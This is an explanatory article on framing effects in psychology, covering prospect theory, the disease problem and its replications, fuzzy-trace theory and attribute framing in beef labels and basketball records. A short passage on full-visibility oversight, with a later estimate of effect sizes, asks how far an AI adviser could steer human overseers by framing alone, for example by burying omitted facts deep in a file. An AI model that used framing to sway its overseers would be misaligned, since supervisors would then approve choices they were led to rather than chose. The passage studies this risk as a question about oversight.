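# Framing effects: how presentation changes choices when the facts are the same

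## What it means to present the same facts in two ways

A train that runs on time nine days in ten runs late one day in ten. Whenever one description is true, so is the other, yet people often judge something differently depending on which of two such descriptions they read. A frame is one of several ways of wording, arranging or ordering the same facts. When the frame changes people's judgments or choices, psychologists call the difference a framing effect.

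The modern study of framing goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they used the term "decision frame" for a person's own conception of the options, what might follow from each and how likely that is. They wrote that this conception is shaped by the wording of the problem and also by the person's norms and habits. Other disciplines use "frame" for features of the message itself, and in their review *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) complain that no single good definition exists. The message sense is the useful one for asking what an adviser can do, since an adviser controls the message and can only hope to affect the conception.

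Framing effects interest theorists of rational choice because they conflict with description invariance, the principle that a rational choice does not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the chooser sees. Tversky and Kahneman held in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that any theory of how people ought to choose needs this principle, and that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Their earlier paper compares frames to viewpoints. The nearer of two mountains may look taller to a hiker, but the hiker's judgment of which is taller should not reverse when the hiker moves.

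Breaking the principle can lead people to choose a worse option, as one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss, which 3% chose, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, at the same odds. When the researchers showed another 86 people the two combined bets, all 86 chose the better one.

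Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that invariance would hold if people converted every problem into one standard form (a "canonical representation") before choosing. Vision does something somewhat like this automatically, so a white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks round and white, even though its image on the eye is oval and greyish. People make no such automatic conversion when they choose. Invariance would also hold for anyone who ranked bets purely by expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions, because the average is the same however the bet is written. Most people do not choose that way, so how a problem is presented can affect their choice.

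### Equivalence and emphasis

The train is a case of equivalence framing, in which the descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances. In emphasis framing, each presentation stresses different facts or considerations, so the content is not strictly the same. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a politician talking about homeless families, who may stress either a child's right to safe housing or the cost of shelters and emergency services. Researchers on political communication mostly study emphasis frames, and a review that Brugman cites put the share at about nine in ten. These frames are closer to how people really argue, but the results are harder to interpret because a change of opinion may be a response to the content rather than to how it was presented.

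The distinction matters less when the audience already has all the facts. If someone has the full budget in front of them, a speaker who stresses shelter costs adds no information and changes only what they focus on.

Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses. The standard example is the 1981 problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in either positive or negative terms. For example, a shop can label the same ground beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". An order effect is a difference in final judgment caused by the sequence in which a person sees the same items. A manager who reads an applicant's strengths before the weaknesses may rate the applicant differently from one who reads the weaknesses first.

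### When a framing effect is an error

Whether a framing effect is a mistake depends on what "equivalent" means. Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced a stricter condition called informational equivalence, which two frames meet if the listener can infer nothing relevant to their decision from the speaker's choice of frame.

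Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. Anyone who knows that a train is on time 90% of the time can deduce that it is late 10% of the time, but Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality* that the listener also learns which description the speaker chose. If people tend to mention lateness when a line is worse than its neighbours, hearing "late 10% of the time" is evidence that the line is worse. Because of this information leakage, Sher and McKenzie propose a revised principle that only informationally equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision. *On glasses half full or half empty* (Caamaño-Alegre, 2021) similarly argues that one has to settle what a reasonable listener would take a description to mean before asking whether the listener chose rationally.

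Listeners do seem to make such inferences, which can be wrong. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a short report of a study in which girls and boys scored equally in mathematics. Half read that girls do just as well as boys, and half that boys do just as well as girls. The sentences are logically equivalent, but the group that comes second sounds like the standard. When asked which sex was naturally more skilled at mathematics, 385 of the 597 picked the group that came second. They also scored higher on a separate test of reading this kind of hint, averaging 80% correct against 70% for the others. So the effect looks more like a fair guess at what a writer believes than like confusion. But the experimenters had assigned the wording at random, so it reflected no writer's belief and carried no information about girls or boys.

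Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. It works on odds. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and the rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the message if the claim is true ÷ probability of the message if the claim is false)

Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a line is less reliable than its neighbours. The staff can describe the line as "late 10% of the time" or "on time 90% of the time". They choose the "late" wording with probability 0.8 if the line is less reliable and 0.4 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so hearing "late" doubles the odds from 0.43 to 0.86 and raises the traveller's belief to 0.46. The traveller is right to react to the wording. If the staff instead choose the wording by tossing a coin, they say "late" with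 probability 0.5 whether or not the line is less reliable. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the belief stays at 0.3.

An ideal reasoner who already has all the facts learns nothing from the speaker's choice of words, just as if the speaker had chosen them by coin toss. This is true whatever the speaker's habits, because a speaker can choose words only on the basis of what the speaker knows. Suppose the speaker and listener share the complete record of every line, and from it the listener puts the chance of a breakdown tomorrow at 0.3. Given that record, the speaker is 80% likely to use the word "late". The speaker knows nothing beyond the record, so that figure is the same whether or not the train will break down tomorrow. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the listener's estimate stays at 0.3. This holds even if the speaker picks the word purely for its persuasive force. Since the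 listener's belief stays the same, so does the listener's choice, provided that the listener cares about outcomes and not about the words for them.

Leakage therefore cannot justify a framing effect in someone who has all of the speaker's information and knows it, though someone who suspects the speaker of holding something back may still sensibly draw inferences from the wording. The framing effects that remain come mostly from human limits, since people do not effortlessly work out every consequence of the facts as an ideal reasoner would. In an example Caamaño-Alegre borrows from the philosopher Ivan Moscati, a number "not greater than 2" and a number "not greater than the 12th root of 4096" meet the same condition, since twelve 2s multiplied together make 4,096, but a sensible person could accept one and doubt the other. Presentation can also help a person who already has every fact,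 as it did when the bets were added up.

### Measuring a framing effect

Most experimenters randomly assign people to groups and show each group one frame, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the frame. Experimenters can also show both frames to the same people. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) used each design in turn in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*. In their first study, each participant saw one frame of each problem. Framing had substantial effects, and asking people to justify their choices did not make these effects less common.

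Comparing groups that saw different versions shows only the net change in answers. Suppose that 60% of one group choose the safe option and 40% of the other do. Perhaps 20 people in every hundred would change their answer with the frame. Or perhaps 40 would change in one direction and 20 in the other, which gives the same totals with three times as many people whose answer depends on the wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that group comparisons alone cannot show accurately how far framing affects moral judgments, and they ran a study in which the same people answered both versions.

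In that design, people who notice the resemblance between two questions may repeat their first answer, and effects are often smaller than in group comparisons. Researchers try to hide the resemblance with filler questions or a delay, and Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, ran three experiments on whether this works. A repeated answer may not spoil the measurement, though, because a person who sees that two questions are the same and answers them alike is satisfying description invariance. Group comparisons have the advantage of resembling ordinary life, where someone reading a recommendation rarely sees it worded the other way.

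For a choice between two options, the simplest measure of a framing effect is the percentage-point change in the share of people who choose one of them. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of a handbook for reviewers of medical trials, calls this the risk difference and also lists the odds ratio. The odds of choosing an option are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who do not. The odds ratio is the odds under one frame divided by the odds under the other, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

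Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. It suits ratings on a scale. For choices between two options, researchers convert another measure into d. A common method assumes that each person has a hidden strength of preference and picks the option when that strength passes a threshold. It also assumes that these strengths vary across people along a bell-like curve called the logistic. Under these assumptions, d is √3/π (about 0.55) times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. As a rough guide, the psychologist Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

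With the invented figures of 60% under one frame and 40% under the other, the shift is 20 percentage points. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 40/60 = 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Its natural logarithm is 0.81, and multiplying that by 0.55 gives a d of about 0.45.

The measures can rank the same results differently, because a shift of 20 points near the top of the scale multiplies the odds by more than the same shift in the middle. The table adds a second invented case and two results from the mathematics experiment. For the experiment, the percentages are the shares of participants who called boys more skilled. Holmes and colleagues analysed the people who named the key sentence as an influence on their answer separately from the 29% who did not.

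| Case | One frame | Other frame | Shift | Odds ratio | d (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, middle of the scale | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Invented, top of the scale | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 6.33 | 1.02 |
| Holmes and colleagues, sentence named | 51% | 29% | 22 points | 2.55 | 0.52 |
| Holmes and colleagues, sentence not named | 77% | 35% | 42 points | 6.31 | 1.02 |

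The shift in percentage points shows more directly how many decisions a change of wording would alter. Odds ratios and d are better for comparing studies whose starting levels or scales differ.

### Full-visibility oversight

People who supervise an AI system often rely on what the system shows them, such as a summary, a list of evidence, or a request for approval. An obvious safeguard is full-visibility oversight, in which the human can see every fact the AI has, though the AI may still choose how to present them. An ideal reasoner following Bayes' rule would be unaffected by that choice. Human supervisors have limited time and attention, and they usually see one frame and not its alternative. How far can an AI steer them by controlling only the presentation, and does such steering defeat full-visibility oversight?

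## Six hundred lives: choices between a sure outcome and a gamble

The most famous framing experiment concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman gave students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia a short questionnaire in class. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak and could adopt one of two programmes, with exact scientific estimates of each one's effects.

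One group of 152 people read a version that described the results as lives saved. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose Program A and 28% chose Program B. Another group of 155 read the same story with the results described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this second group, 22% chose the sure option and 78% chose the gamble.

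Programs A and C have the same result, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and B and D are the same gamble. The average number of survivors is 200 in every case. A person can sensibly prefer the sure option because gambling with lives is unattractive, or prefer the gamble because it is the only way everyone might live. But that preference should stay the same when the wording changes, and about half of the students would apparently have switched. The share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points, which converts to a d of about 1.2.

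### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risks, which they had published two years earlier. In the first phase of a choice, the person frames the problem, which includes settling on a reference point, the situation that counts as "no change". In the second phase, the person scores each option and takes the one with the higher score.

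The wording has its effect in the first phase. People who read "saved" tend to compare the outcome with everyone dying, so they see 200 survivors as a gain, while people who read "die" tend to compare it with nobody dying, so they see 400 deaths as a loss.

In the second phase, people respond less and less to each additional unit of gain or loss. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. The same is true of losses. Losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 looks better than losing 400 for certain.

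According to the theory, people also weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion, and they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate or large ones.

Eleven years later Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on all this. They had 25 graduate students sit through three one-hour sessions at a computer. On each trial the screen showed a gamble for money next to a series of sure amounts, and the student marked which of them he or she would rather have. The point at which a student switched gave the sure amount worth as much to that student as the gamble. The formulas that fitted these amounts were:

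value of a gain x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

weight of a probability p = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The constant c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. All four numbers are medians across the 25 students. On the fitted curves, a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of $200, and a sure loss of $100 is as unpleasant as a 64% chance of losing $200.

An option's score in the disease problem is the value of its outcome multiplied by the weight of its probability. A certain outcome has a weight of 1. The outcomes "no one saved" and "nobody dies" are at the reference point, so they have a value of zero and add nothing to the score.

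| Option | Value of the outcome | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved for certain | 105.9 | 1 | 106 |
| One-in-three chance that 600 are saved | 278.5 | 0.336 | 94 |
| 400 die for certain | −438.5 | 1 | −439 |
| Two-in-three chance that 600 die | −626.6 | 0.564 | −353 |

The sure option wins among the gains, 106 to 94, and the gamble wins among the losses, −353 to −439. That is the reversal.

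Loss aversion plays no part in this calculation, although the reversal is often attributed to it. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both loss options, so without it the sure option scores −195 and the gamble −157, and the gamble still wins. Probability weighting has little effect on the gains, because the weight of 0.336 is almost exactly one third. It matters more for the losses, where using the plain probability of two thirds would give the gamble a score of −418, still ahead of the sure option but by much less. The flattening of the value curve is enough to produce the whole reversal, provided that the reader accepts the reference point that the wording suggests.

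Description invariance fails because of that proviso. Prospect theory describes how a reference point affects choices, but it explains much less about why readers don't work out the other reference point when they easily could.

Another reason to treat the sum as an illustration is that its numbers come from students choosing between amounts of money, and nobody fitted them to human lives. The scores also rank the options without predicting how many people will choose each. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, objects that the theory, taken literally, predicts that everyone in one group will choose A and everyone in the other will choose D, whereas about a quarter of each group did otherwise. The review cites a comparison of four formal models by Huizenga and colleagues, in which a mixture of the models fitted most people's choices better than any single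 one.

Still, the theory accounts for more than the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman also invented a two-stage game in which players have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and otherwise win nothing. Before the game begins, players choose whether they would get a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45 in the second stage. Of 85 people, 74% picked the $30. Another 81 people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same two bets, since 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% picked the $30. One in ten participants, chosen at random beforehand, played for real money.

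The 1992 formulas also reproduce this result. If players think about the second stage as though they had already reached it, the $30 scores 19.9 and the chance of $45 scores 17.3. In the direct choice, the scores are 5.8 and 7.4, so the preference reverses. Tversky and Kahneman called the attraction of the $30 in the staged version "pseudocertainty" because the money only looks certain. Splitting one probability into two shifted choices by 32 percentage points, even though players had every number they needed to recombine them.

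Some support for reference points comes from animals, which cannot be misled by words. Kühberger describes an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik in which starlings learned to expect either one pellet of food or seven after pecking a key. They then chose between a reliable four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Both options were gains for birds used to one pellet and losses for birds used to seven. Their preferences differed in much the way people's do.

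### Replications

The effect is real, but about half as large as it appeared in the original experiment. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) reported the first Many Labs project in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They tested the disease problem and a dozen other classic findings on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Twenty-seven samples were tested in a laboratory and nine online, and 11 were from outside the United States. The researchers removed the word "Asian" from the problem and named each participant's own country. The overall effect size (d) was 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67, compared with their estimate of 1.13 for the original experiment.

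The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and did not significantly reverse in any. Many samples had only 80 to 100 people, so a few nonsignificant results would be expected by chance. Results varied between samples no more than chance would produce, and it made no detectable difference whether people were American or foreign, in a laboratory or at home. If people would otherwise divide evenly between the two options, a d of 0.60 means that roughly 63% take the sure option under one wording and 37% under the other.

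Reviews of the older literature give a wider range. In 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average d of 0.31, though many of the experiments differed considerably from the disease problem. A 2018 update with Steiger, which corrected for publication bias, gave 0.52, with estimates from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design. In a narrower set of more than 40 studies close to the original, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points.

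In 2022, DeKay and colleagues tested whether the effect extends beyond this one story, in which both options have the same average result. They ran what they called a metastudy, a large set of small experiments that each combined different features at random. As Kühberger recounts, they varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts, the layout and the order of the options. They also used 13 different probabilities and included some pairs of options with unequal average results. The effect persisted across nearly all of these changes and averaged about 26 points.

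The framing effect also occurs with real money. Experimenters cannot easily take money from participants, but they can give them $6 and then offer a choice between losing $4 for certain and a two-in-three chance of losing all $6. Kühberger and colleagues used choices of this kind and found the usual pattern with both real and imaginary payments, except when the sums were tiny, in which case people gambled under either framing. Time pressure has made the effect larger in some experiments, and forcing people to deliberate has made it smaller. The effect is not consistently linked to a person's thinking style, and skill with numbers makes little difference. Expertise does not obviously protect people from it, since Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty.

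The 1981 paper also contained a problem about shopping. A shopper is about to buy one item for $15 and another for $125, and learns that a branch 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. When the discount was on the cheaper item, 68% said they would make the trip, compared with 29% when it was on the more expensive one. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the problem with 7,228 people, updating the prices and the goods (a ceramic vase and a wall hanging). The corresponding figures were 49% and 32%, an effect size of d = 0.40.

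Prospect theory fits this result if shoppers measure a discount against the price of the item it applies to. On the 1992 value curve, the difference in value between $15 and $10 is about 30% larger than the difference between $125 and $120. The bill and the journey are the same in both versions, so a shopper who cares only about money and time has no reason to treat them differently. The versions are not strictly two descriptions of one situation, though, because the discount is on a different item.

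In 2020 the imaginary disease acquired a real counterpart, and several teams tried the problem again. Brian Gaines, a political scientist, ran it during the pandemic and did not reproduce the original result. Others did. Otterbring and colleagues (2021), in *Replication and extension of framing effects to compliance with health behaviors during pandemics*, found the effect in two experiments, whether the disease was real or invented. An international survey of 88,181 people between March and May 2020, which *Replicating the "Asian Disease" Framing Paradigm During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic* describes, found an effect larger than in ordinary times. Im and Chen, whose work Kühberger's review covers, reported an effect of about the Many Labs size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. (The two giant samples appear to come from the same survey, so they should not count as independent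 confirmations.)

Inattention may be part of the reason for the failure. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) report 33 replications of 12 earlier experiments, including gain and loss framing, run early in the pandemic. The effects were nearly always in the same direction as before but averaged 73% of their earlier size. Peyton and colleagues suggest they were smaller because online participants were paying less attention. One failure among so many successes casts little doubt on the framing effect, though it does show that the effect can fail to appear in a single sample.

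### The 400 people nobody mentions

The two versions may not contain the same facts. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out what happens to the other 200, while both gambles list every possible outcome. The sure options are equivalent only if the reader assumes that the other 400 die in the first version and the other 200 survive in the second.

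In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, Program A saves more people than Program B on average, and Program C saves fewer than Program D. It would then be sensible to choose A over B and D over C, and the experiment would show that people read English normally, not that they violate description invariance.

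The psychologist David Mandel tested this in 2014 by adding the word "exactly". The difference between the frames shrank to 16 points (59% against 43%). On the blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson reported repeating Mandel's procedure with about 98 people in each group, compared with about 38 in his. They still found a strong framing effect with "exactly" included. The larger sample deserves more weight, so a misreading of the number is probably not the main cause of the effect.

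The omission could matter even to someone who understands that 400 will die, because the sure option mentions only something good in one version and only something bad in the other. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, uses this difference to explain people's choices without a curve or a reference point. According to the theory, people take in the exact numbers but tend to decide by the gist, the simplest version of the information that separates the options. The gist of Program A is that some people will be saved, and the gist of Program B is that some will be saved or none will. Saving some is better than saving none, so people tend to choose A. In the other version, the sure option means that some die, and the gamble means that some die or none die. None dying is better than some dying, so people tend to choose the gamble.

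The two theories predict different results when experimenters cut words from the gamble. In prospect theory, saving no one has a value of zero in the gain version, so deleting the two-in-three chance of it should not change the gamble's value. In fuzzy-trace theory, that phrase makes the gamble unattractive. Without it, both options mean "some saved", so the framing effect should vanish. Deleting the other half instead leaves a choice between a sure 200 saved and a two-in-three chance that no one is saved. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts a larger effect here because only the contrast between some and none remains. Experimenters have repeatedly found that the effect vanishes with the first deletion and grows with the second.

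One objection is that these cuts also make the gamble ambiguous. DeKay (2026) notes in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that researchers working with Reyna responded by training participants to fill in whatever a description left out. Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported in 2016 that framing effects persisted after such clarification, so it seems that knowing the missing information does not have the same effect as seeing it when choosing.

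The explicated valence account, a close relative of fuzzy-trace theory, makes even fewer assumptions. It classifies an option as good if its description mentions only good things, bad if it mentions only bad things, and mixed if it mentions both. In the standard problem, people prefer a good sure option to a mixed gamble, and a mixed gamble to a bad sure option. Prospect theory has difficulty matching this account because it does not specify how readers treat the unstated half of an outcome or a negative phrase such as "400 people will not be saved".

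### Choices between complete descriptions

If omission fully explained the effect, it should disappear when both versions mention everything. DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. A description of the sure option can give its good side, its bad side or both, and so can a description of the gamble. That makes nine possible versions worded in terms of lives saved and nine in terms of deaths, which can be paired in 81 ways. They tested all 81 pairings on 906 people online and 521 students.

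The size of the framing effect depended heavily on how much each description revealed, as fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account predict, but a considerable effect remained after accounting for this. Online, the effect appeared even when both options were fully described, although most earlier experiments had found none in that case. This was the most surprising result but also the most weakly supported, because only 97 people across the two samples had faced that comparison.

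DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, recruited to resemble the national population in sex, race, region and income, though people without education beyond high school were still underrepresented. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and always saw the same kind of description. He randomized the order of the two options because the sure one had always come first in the earlier experiment. He assigned 477 people to complete descriptions. With the numbers from the classic problem, a complete description of the sure option would read either "200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved" or "200 will not die and 400 will die." Both possible results of the gamble were spelled out in the same terms.

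The table shows how often people chose the gamble. A positive shift means they chose it more often when they read about deaths or other losses, as in the 1981 study.

| What the descriptions contain | Gain version | Loss version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | 24 points |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 10 points |
| Sure option gives only the half it normally omits | 35.2% | 25.5% | −10 points |
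| Gamble omits "none saved" or "none die" | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
| Gamble gives only "none saved" or "none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71 points |

The standard wording shifted choices by 24 points (d = 0.59), almost exactly the Many Labs result. Complete descriptions cut the shift to 10 points (d of about 0.26). In DeKay's statistical model, which allows for some people being more willing to gamble than others, the odds ratio for complete descriptions was 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. Complete descriptions therefore removed more than half of the effect, but the remainder was too consistent to be sampling error. It was significant in three of the four stories and regardless of which option came first.

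The earlier null results are fairly easy to reconcile with this. Most of those experiments had fewer than 100 people choosing between complete descriptions, too few to detect a difference of 10 points reliably. Many also took place outside the United States or used other procedures, so DeKay does not rule out real differences between the populations or tasks.

Neither of the main theories fully explains these results. Prospect theory cannot explain why they vary so much from one row of the table to the next. Fuzzy-trace theory explains that variation well, but all three forms that DeKay tested predict no framing effect when the descriptions are complete, because the comparisons of "some" with "none" cancel out.

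DeKay suggests that a negative phrase is milder than a plain one. "400 people will not be saved" sounds less terrible than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less wonderful than "no people will die". If the good half of an option scores +1 and the bad half −1, a complete gamble averages zero. But if the negative phrases are milder, the complete sure option averages above zero in the gain version and below zero in the loss version, even though its description contains every fact. With the values that best fit the data, the averages are +0.39 and −0.39.

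This account predicts that complete descriptions will produce 39% of the standard effect. The actual shifts were 10 points with complete descriptions and 24 with standard ones, or about 42%. DeKay devised the account after the experiment was designed, which is a reason for caution, but the same figures also fitted the two samples from 2024 better than any version of fuzzy-trace theory did. A related finding in Kühberger's review also supports the account. When people rated the options one at a time, the frame changed their opinion of the sure option but hardly affected their opinion of the gamble.

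When people have complete descriptions of the options, the best estimate is that the wording changes about ten answers in every hundred. Most of DeKay's participants who had complete descriptions took the sure option in both versions, 75% in one and 65% in the other, so the majority did not reverse as it had in 1981. An adviser who used wording to get one particular person to gamble would usually fail, but could change a substantial number of choices over thousands of similar decisions by many people.

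Ten points could be too high or too low an estimate of how much framing would sway an overseer who has all of the adviser's information. It could be too high because the participants knew nothing about the disease beyond what they read. Some may have taken "saved" as a hint that 200 survivors was more than anyone had expected, and such information leakage should not sway this overseer. The options were also equally good on average, which is when a small influence should matter most.

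It could be too low because DeKay placed the missing half in the same sentence as the rest, while an overseer with access to every fact may have to look for it. If an adviser reports that 200 people will be saved and the other 400 appear on page nine of the file, a busy overseer may respond much like the readers of the standard wording, whose choices shifted by 24 points. The shift could be even larger. In the last row of the table, the share of people choosing the gamble went from 11% to 82% between two descriptions that were each accurate but incomplete. A full record lets the overseer undo that effect only if they look up what the adviser left out and keep it in mind while choosing.

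## Lean beef and missed shots: describing one attribute in two ways

Much of the framing effect in choices between gambles comes from what the descriptions leave out. Attribute framing still changes people's opinions, even though it leaves out less. It gives a single percentage, and readers can usually subtract that from 100 to find the other.

In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) had consumers rate ground beef on qualities such as taste, leanness and greasiness. Some rated beef labelled "75% lean" and others beef labelled "25% fat". The "lean" beef got better ratings. When consumers tasted the meat before rating it, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

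Levin and Gaeth used an averaging model to explain the effect of tasting. In this model, an opinion is a weighted average of everything the person knows about the product. Suppose that a shopper scores "lean" at 8 out of 10, "fat" at 4 and ground beef in general at 5, and gives the label and the general opinion equal weight. The shopper then rates the beef 6.5 if it is labeled by its lean content and 4.5 if it is labeled by its fat content. If the shopper tastes the beef, scores the taste at 6, and gives it as much weight as the other two together, the ratings become 6.25 and 5.25. The gap halves because the label keeps its score but now makes up a quarter of the average instead of half.

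Donovan and Jalleh (1999), in *Positively versus Negatively Framed Product Attributes*, repeated the ratings with undergraduates and added a third label, "75% fat free". They analysed the answers of 138 students, each of whom saw one label. Ratings ran from 1 (most favourable) to 5.

| Rating | "75% lean" | "75% fat free" | "25% fat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy | 2.99 | 3.11 | 3.70 |
| Taste | 2.27 | 2.47 | 3.05 |
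| Quality | 2.58 | 2.67 | 3.42 |
| Greasiness | 2.80 | 2.65 | 3.51 |
| Lean or fat | 2.52 | 2.46 | 3.50 |

The "25% fat" beef did worse than the "75% lean" beef on every scale, by between 0.7 and 1 point. Donovan and Jalleh had expected no effect among people who worry about fat in their food, since they have the most reason to notice that the two labels mean the same thing. Instead, the 89 students most concerned about fat gave an average taste rating of 2.33 to "75% lean" and 3.49 to "25% fat", where lower is better. The other 49 students' average was 2.48 with either label.

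The labels in this standard example of attribute framing may not have meant the same thing to everyone. In a follow-up, Donovan and Jalleh showed 45 students all three labels together and asked what the meat contained. Forty-three took "25% fat" to mean 25% fat, but only 27 thought that "75% lean" beef was 25% fat. Eleven put its fat content lower and six put it higher. Donovan and Jalleh point out that a hamburger can also contain flour and spices.

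That cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of the students said without prompting that the three labels described the same meat. Yet none of the 45 chose the "25% fat" beef. One said, "I know they're the same, but I wouldn't buy the 25% fat one."

### Associations, reasons and hints

*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) sets out three explanations for results like these. The oldest, proposed by Levin, is that positive words bring pleasant associations to mind and negative words bring unpleasant ones, and these associations affect people's opinion of the product. When Donovan and Jalleh asked students what the words alone suggested, 44% gave a positive answer to "lean" and 2% a negative one. For "fat", none gave a positive answer and 40% gave a negative one. More than half the answers for each word were neutral.

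According to query theory, the effect comes from the order in which people look for reasons. Someone who reads "lean" first thinks of reasons to like the beef, then of its faults. The first search produces more reasons, so they view the beef favourably. Someone who reads "fat" thinks of the faults first.

The third explanation is information leakage, which McKenzie and Nelson demonstrated in 2003 with a half-filled cup. Speakers were more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had started out full. The phrase describes the same level as "half full", but it also suggests what the level was before.

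Speakers tend to name whichever quantity is larger than usual or expected. "75% lean" therefore suggests that this ground beef is leaner than most, and so good, while "25% fat" suggests that it is fattier than most, and so bad. Leong and colleagues call the usual or expected level a reference point. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* stresses that this differs from the reference point in prospect theory, because prospect theory has no speaker whose intentions a person might guess.

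A speaker's choice of words can also reveal what they think of the thing described. Sher and McKenzie found that speakers were more likely to mention a research team's "failure rate" when the team was plainly inept, and its "success rate" when it was excellent. In an earlier experiment by Duchon, Dunegan and Barton, people gave less money to a team when they read about its unsuccessful projects than when they read about its successful ones. They may have taken the description as an implicit recommendation.

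The beef ratings give leakage some support. Donovan and Jalleh asked whether the labelled beef had more or less fat than average for its type. About 44% of those who saw a 75% label thought it had less, compared with 22% of those who saw "25% fat". After the researchers adjusted for these answers, the labels no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to buy, but they still had one on all four quality ratings. The adjustment may be too small, because a question with three possible answers measures only roughly what someone has inferred.

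### Passing on the hint without the words

That kind of adjustment cannot show that the inference causes the opinion, since people who like a product may guess it is leaner than average. Leong and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two possibilities. They asked 414 students in San Diego to imagine recruiting high-school basketball players for a college team. A file described one player, whose record was "quite unusual". Basketball avoids the problem of flour and spices, because every shot a player does not make is a miss.

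Some of the students read that the player had made 40% of his shots, and others read that he had missed 60%. Both groups rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. The average was 4.93 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed", which is the usual framing effect, with a d of 0.81.

The other students worked in pairs without meeting. The first member of each pair read one of the two descriptions and, instead of rating the player, estimated how many shots a typical high-school player makes or misses. The second member later sat at the same computer and read that estimate, presented as a fact about typical players, along with the statement that the player had "made 40% of his shots and missed 60% of his shots". The second member then rated him. Every student who gave a rating in this part of the experiment therefore read the same description of the player, and only the figure for typical players varied.

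Students who had read "made" estimated on average that typical players make 42% of their shots, compared with 49% for those who had read "missed". Through these estimates alone, the wording also affected their partners' ratings of the player. Partners rated him 5.50 on average when the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed" (d = 0.40).

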